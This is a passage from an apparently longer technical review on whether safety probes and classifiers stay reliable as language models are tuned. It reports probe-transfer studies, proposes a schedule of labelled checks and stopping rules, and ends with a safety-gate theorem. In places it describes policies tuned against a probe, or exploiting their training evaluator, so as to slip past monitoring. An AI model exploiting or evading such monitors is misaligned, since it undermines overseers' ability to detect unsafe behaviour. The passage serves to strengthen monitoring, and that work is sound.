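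When they instead refitted the probe after every update, harmful compliance fell substantially. They needed no new labels, because they ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through each updated model. The tuned models seldom refused outright, and many of their answers were broken text or a harmless reinterpretation, such as a chicken recipe in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. A developer can't tell from a probe score whether such an answer is acceptable.

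Linear probes trained from scratch on the tuned models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. This is good evidence that tuning had not erased the information about harmfulness. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the test used 250 answers per class from the same dataset that trained the probes, and the researchers report results from the best layer. The tuned models did not generate these answers, so the test covers changes in their activations but not in their behaviour.

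Ordinary updates seem to do less damage than tuning against the probe. In the single-author preprint *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one a chat model and the other trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on prompts from other sources changed by only −0.015 to +0.053.

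A probe responds only to the part of a change that lies along its weights. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 per cent of the distance between the classes, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected if rotation were the only change. None of these models had been tuned against the probe. Tsatsos had meant to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the ones available differed too little from their base models to provide a test.

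Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming results in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings of them, then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate a model update. With noise of size 0.02, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made most of its errors with high confidence.

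No model was updated in this experiment, and Sahoo and colleagues warn in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. The noise was also larger than they describe. They say it turns an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Independent noise also scatters similar comments in different directions, whereas the updates that Tsatsos studied largely preserved the separation.

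They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount and should leave AUROC almost unchanged. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much an update harms a classifier, but its finding about confidence is more useful. A logistic regression's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary, even when the case is on the wrong side. An operator who watches only average confidence could miss a complete loss of separability.

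### A schedule of checks

Only labelled outputs from the current policy can show whether the classifier still separates them. A workable routine is:

1. Before the run, choose the checkpoints, set aside tasks for each one and write down what will stop the run.
2. At each checkpoint, sample several new outputs per prompt from the current policy, on tasks that played no part in training the classifier, tuning the policy or any earlier check.
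3. Sample outputs from the starting policy on the same tasks.
4. Have people, a simulator or an unrelated model label all the outputs without seeing the classifier's scores.
5. Recompute the within-task AUROC for both policies, and the within-decision AUROC if the score serves as a reward.
6. Apply the stopping rule as written.

The third step is needed because the new tasks may be harder. If the AUROC is 0.75 for the current policy and 0.76 for the starting policy, the tasks are probably the cause of the low AUROC, but if the starting policy's is 0.90, the cause is probably tuning. A few outputs on the tuning tasks are also worth labelling and reporting separately, since the policy has had the most opportunity to exploit the classifier on those tasks.

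A stopping rule might halt the run if the lower end of the AUROC's confidence interval falls below the threshold set before tuning. It should also halt the run if the independent labels show more unsafe outputs while the classifier's scores improve. Developers who set these limits after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse bad results.

As the policy becomes safer, the check gets harder because unsafe outputs are rarer. If only 2 per cent of outputs are unsafe, the evaluator needs to label about 500 from each task to expect ten unsafe ones. Labelling only high-scoring outputs would save work but leave out the unsafe outputs that the classifier misses. The evaluator can sample some score ranges more heavily, provided that each output is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

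Unlabelled data can give a warning between checkpoints. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and how much several verifiers disagree. A sudden change in either is a reason to run the next check early.

### A second evaluator

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) shows one way to get independent labels when people can't read every trajectory. Plaut tuned four language models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Two other models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored trajectories from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut used one model's scores to choose the training pairs and the other's to judge the tuned agent on 72 held-out tasks. He then swapped the two models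 and repeated the experiment, with three random splits of the tasks.

By this measure, agents tuned first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84 per cent of the safety gained in the first stage. An agent that had only learned the quirks of its training evaluator would be less likely to score well with the other one. However, both evaluators used the same instructions and the same list of risks for each task, so both could miss a risk that wasn't on the list. Recording both evaluators' scores during a training run would help, because a growing gap between them is an early sign that the agent is exploiting its training evaluator.

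### How repeated checks wear out a test set

Once a developer changes something in response to results on the test tasks, those tasks become validation tasks. Each further round of changes makes the next result on them less trustworthy.

Using new tasks solves that problem, but a classifier can still pass by luck if the developer makes repeated attempts. Suppose a classifier's true AUROC is 0.70, the pass mark is 0.75 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The classifier then has a 16 per cent chance of passing a test. If the developer retrains it five times without improving it, and tests each version on new tasks, the chance of at least one pass is 58 per cent. Requiring two passes in a row after a failure cuts each version's chance of passing to 2.5 per cent.

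Repeated checks also produce false stops. A classifier whose true AUROC stays at 0.85 would score below 0.75 in 2.3 per cent of such checks, but over 20 independent checks the chance of at least one false stop is 37 per cent. A rule could require a second, larger sample before the run ends for good, with tuning paused in the meantime.

This schedule uses up tasks quickly, since sixty spare tasks at ten per check allow only six checks. A developer can make them last longer by using one fixed set for frequent, informal monitoring and saving the new tasks for decisions about whether to continue, stop or release.

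### Errors that add up over many updates

Checks will sometimes pass a policy they should have stopped, and the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of updates. If 10 per cent of updates are unsafe and a check accepts 2 per cent of those, each update has a 0.2 per cent chance of being both unsafe and accepted. Over 1,000 updates, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe update is 86 per cent.

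Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a single-author preprint, argues that no classifier can avoid this without eventually blocking progress. Let *δ*ₙ be the probability of accepting an unsafe update at step *n*, and *a*ₙ the probability of accepting a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all *δ*ₙ to be finite, which leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe update, and the sum of all *a*ₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends. If safe and unsafe updates overlap enough, then

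*a*ₙ ≤ *C* · *δ*ₙ^*β*

for some constant *C* and some *β* below 1. With *δ*ₙ = 1/*n*² and *β* = 0.9, for example, *a*ₙ is at most *C*/*n*^1.8, which has a finite sum. Tightening the classifier fast enough to limit the risk also limits the total number of safe updates it can be expected to accept.

In the main experiment, a controller with 240 parameters steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each update added random noise to the parameters, and about 19 per cent of such updates left a safe controller safe. A classifier had to accept or reject each of 500 updates.

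| Classifier | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Same network, retrained every 50 updates | 2% | 1% |
| Hybrid with an adaptive safety boundary | 9% | 5% |

None of these met both conditions, and neither did 15 other configurations. But the classifiers could barely tell safe updates from unsafe ones. In three further robot simulations, the two kinds of update were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart, which means an AUROC of at most 0.53 if the scores are normally distributed. Scrivens also tried artificial data with a separation of 2 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.92. The best classifier still failed on this data because it accepted a constant 18.5 per cent of unsafe updates. Any constant error rate adds up without limit over repeated updates, so the classifier was certain to fail if its threshold was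 never tightened.

The theorem concerns an endless series of updates, and Scrivens accepts that it doesn't apply to short deployments with a generous allowance for risk. For a finite series, the same framework gives a ceiling on the expected number of safe updates accepted:

*N* · Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + *d*)

where *N* is the number of updates, *B* is the sum of the *δ*ₙ, and *d* is the separation in standard deviations. With 500 updates, *B* = 1 and an AUROC of 0.95, the ceiling is about 145. A good classifier could therefore let a tuning run make considerable progress at a limited risk. This assumes that the separation holds throughout, and Scrivens tested no updates designed to get past the classifier, whereas tuning on a score pushes the policy in that direction.

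Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a geometric test. The test accepts a new version of the policy only if the new parameters lie within a distance *m*/*L* of a version already verified as safe, where *m* is the verified version's safety margin and *L* is an upper bound on how fast behaviour can change with the parameters. In the main experiment, the test accepted 500 of 500 updates with no errors, but these were about 30 times smaller than the updates the classifiers were tested on, and it would have accepted almost none at that larger size.

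For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens could only estimate *L*, and the verification consisted of a short list of adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, all 42 versions tested passed. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 versions tested failed, and so did the model at the end of the run.
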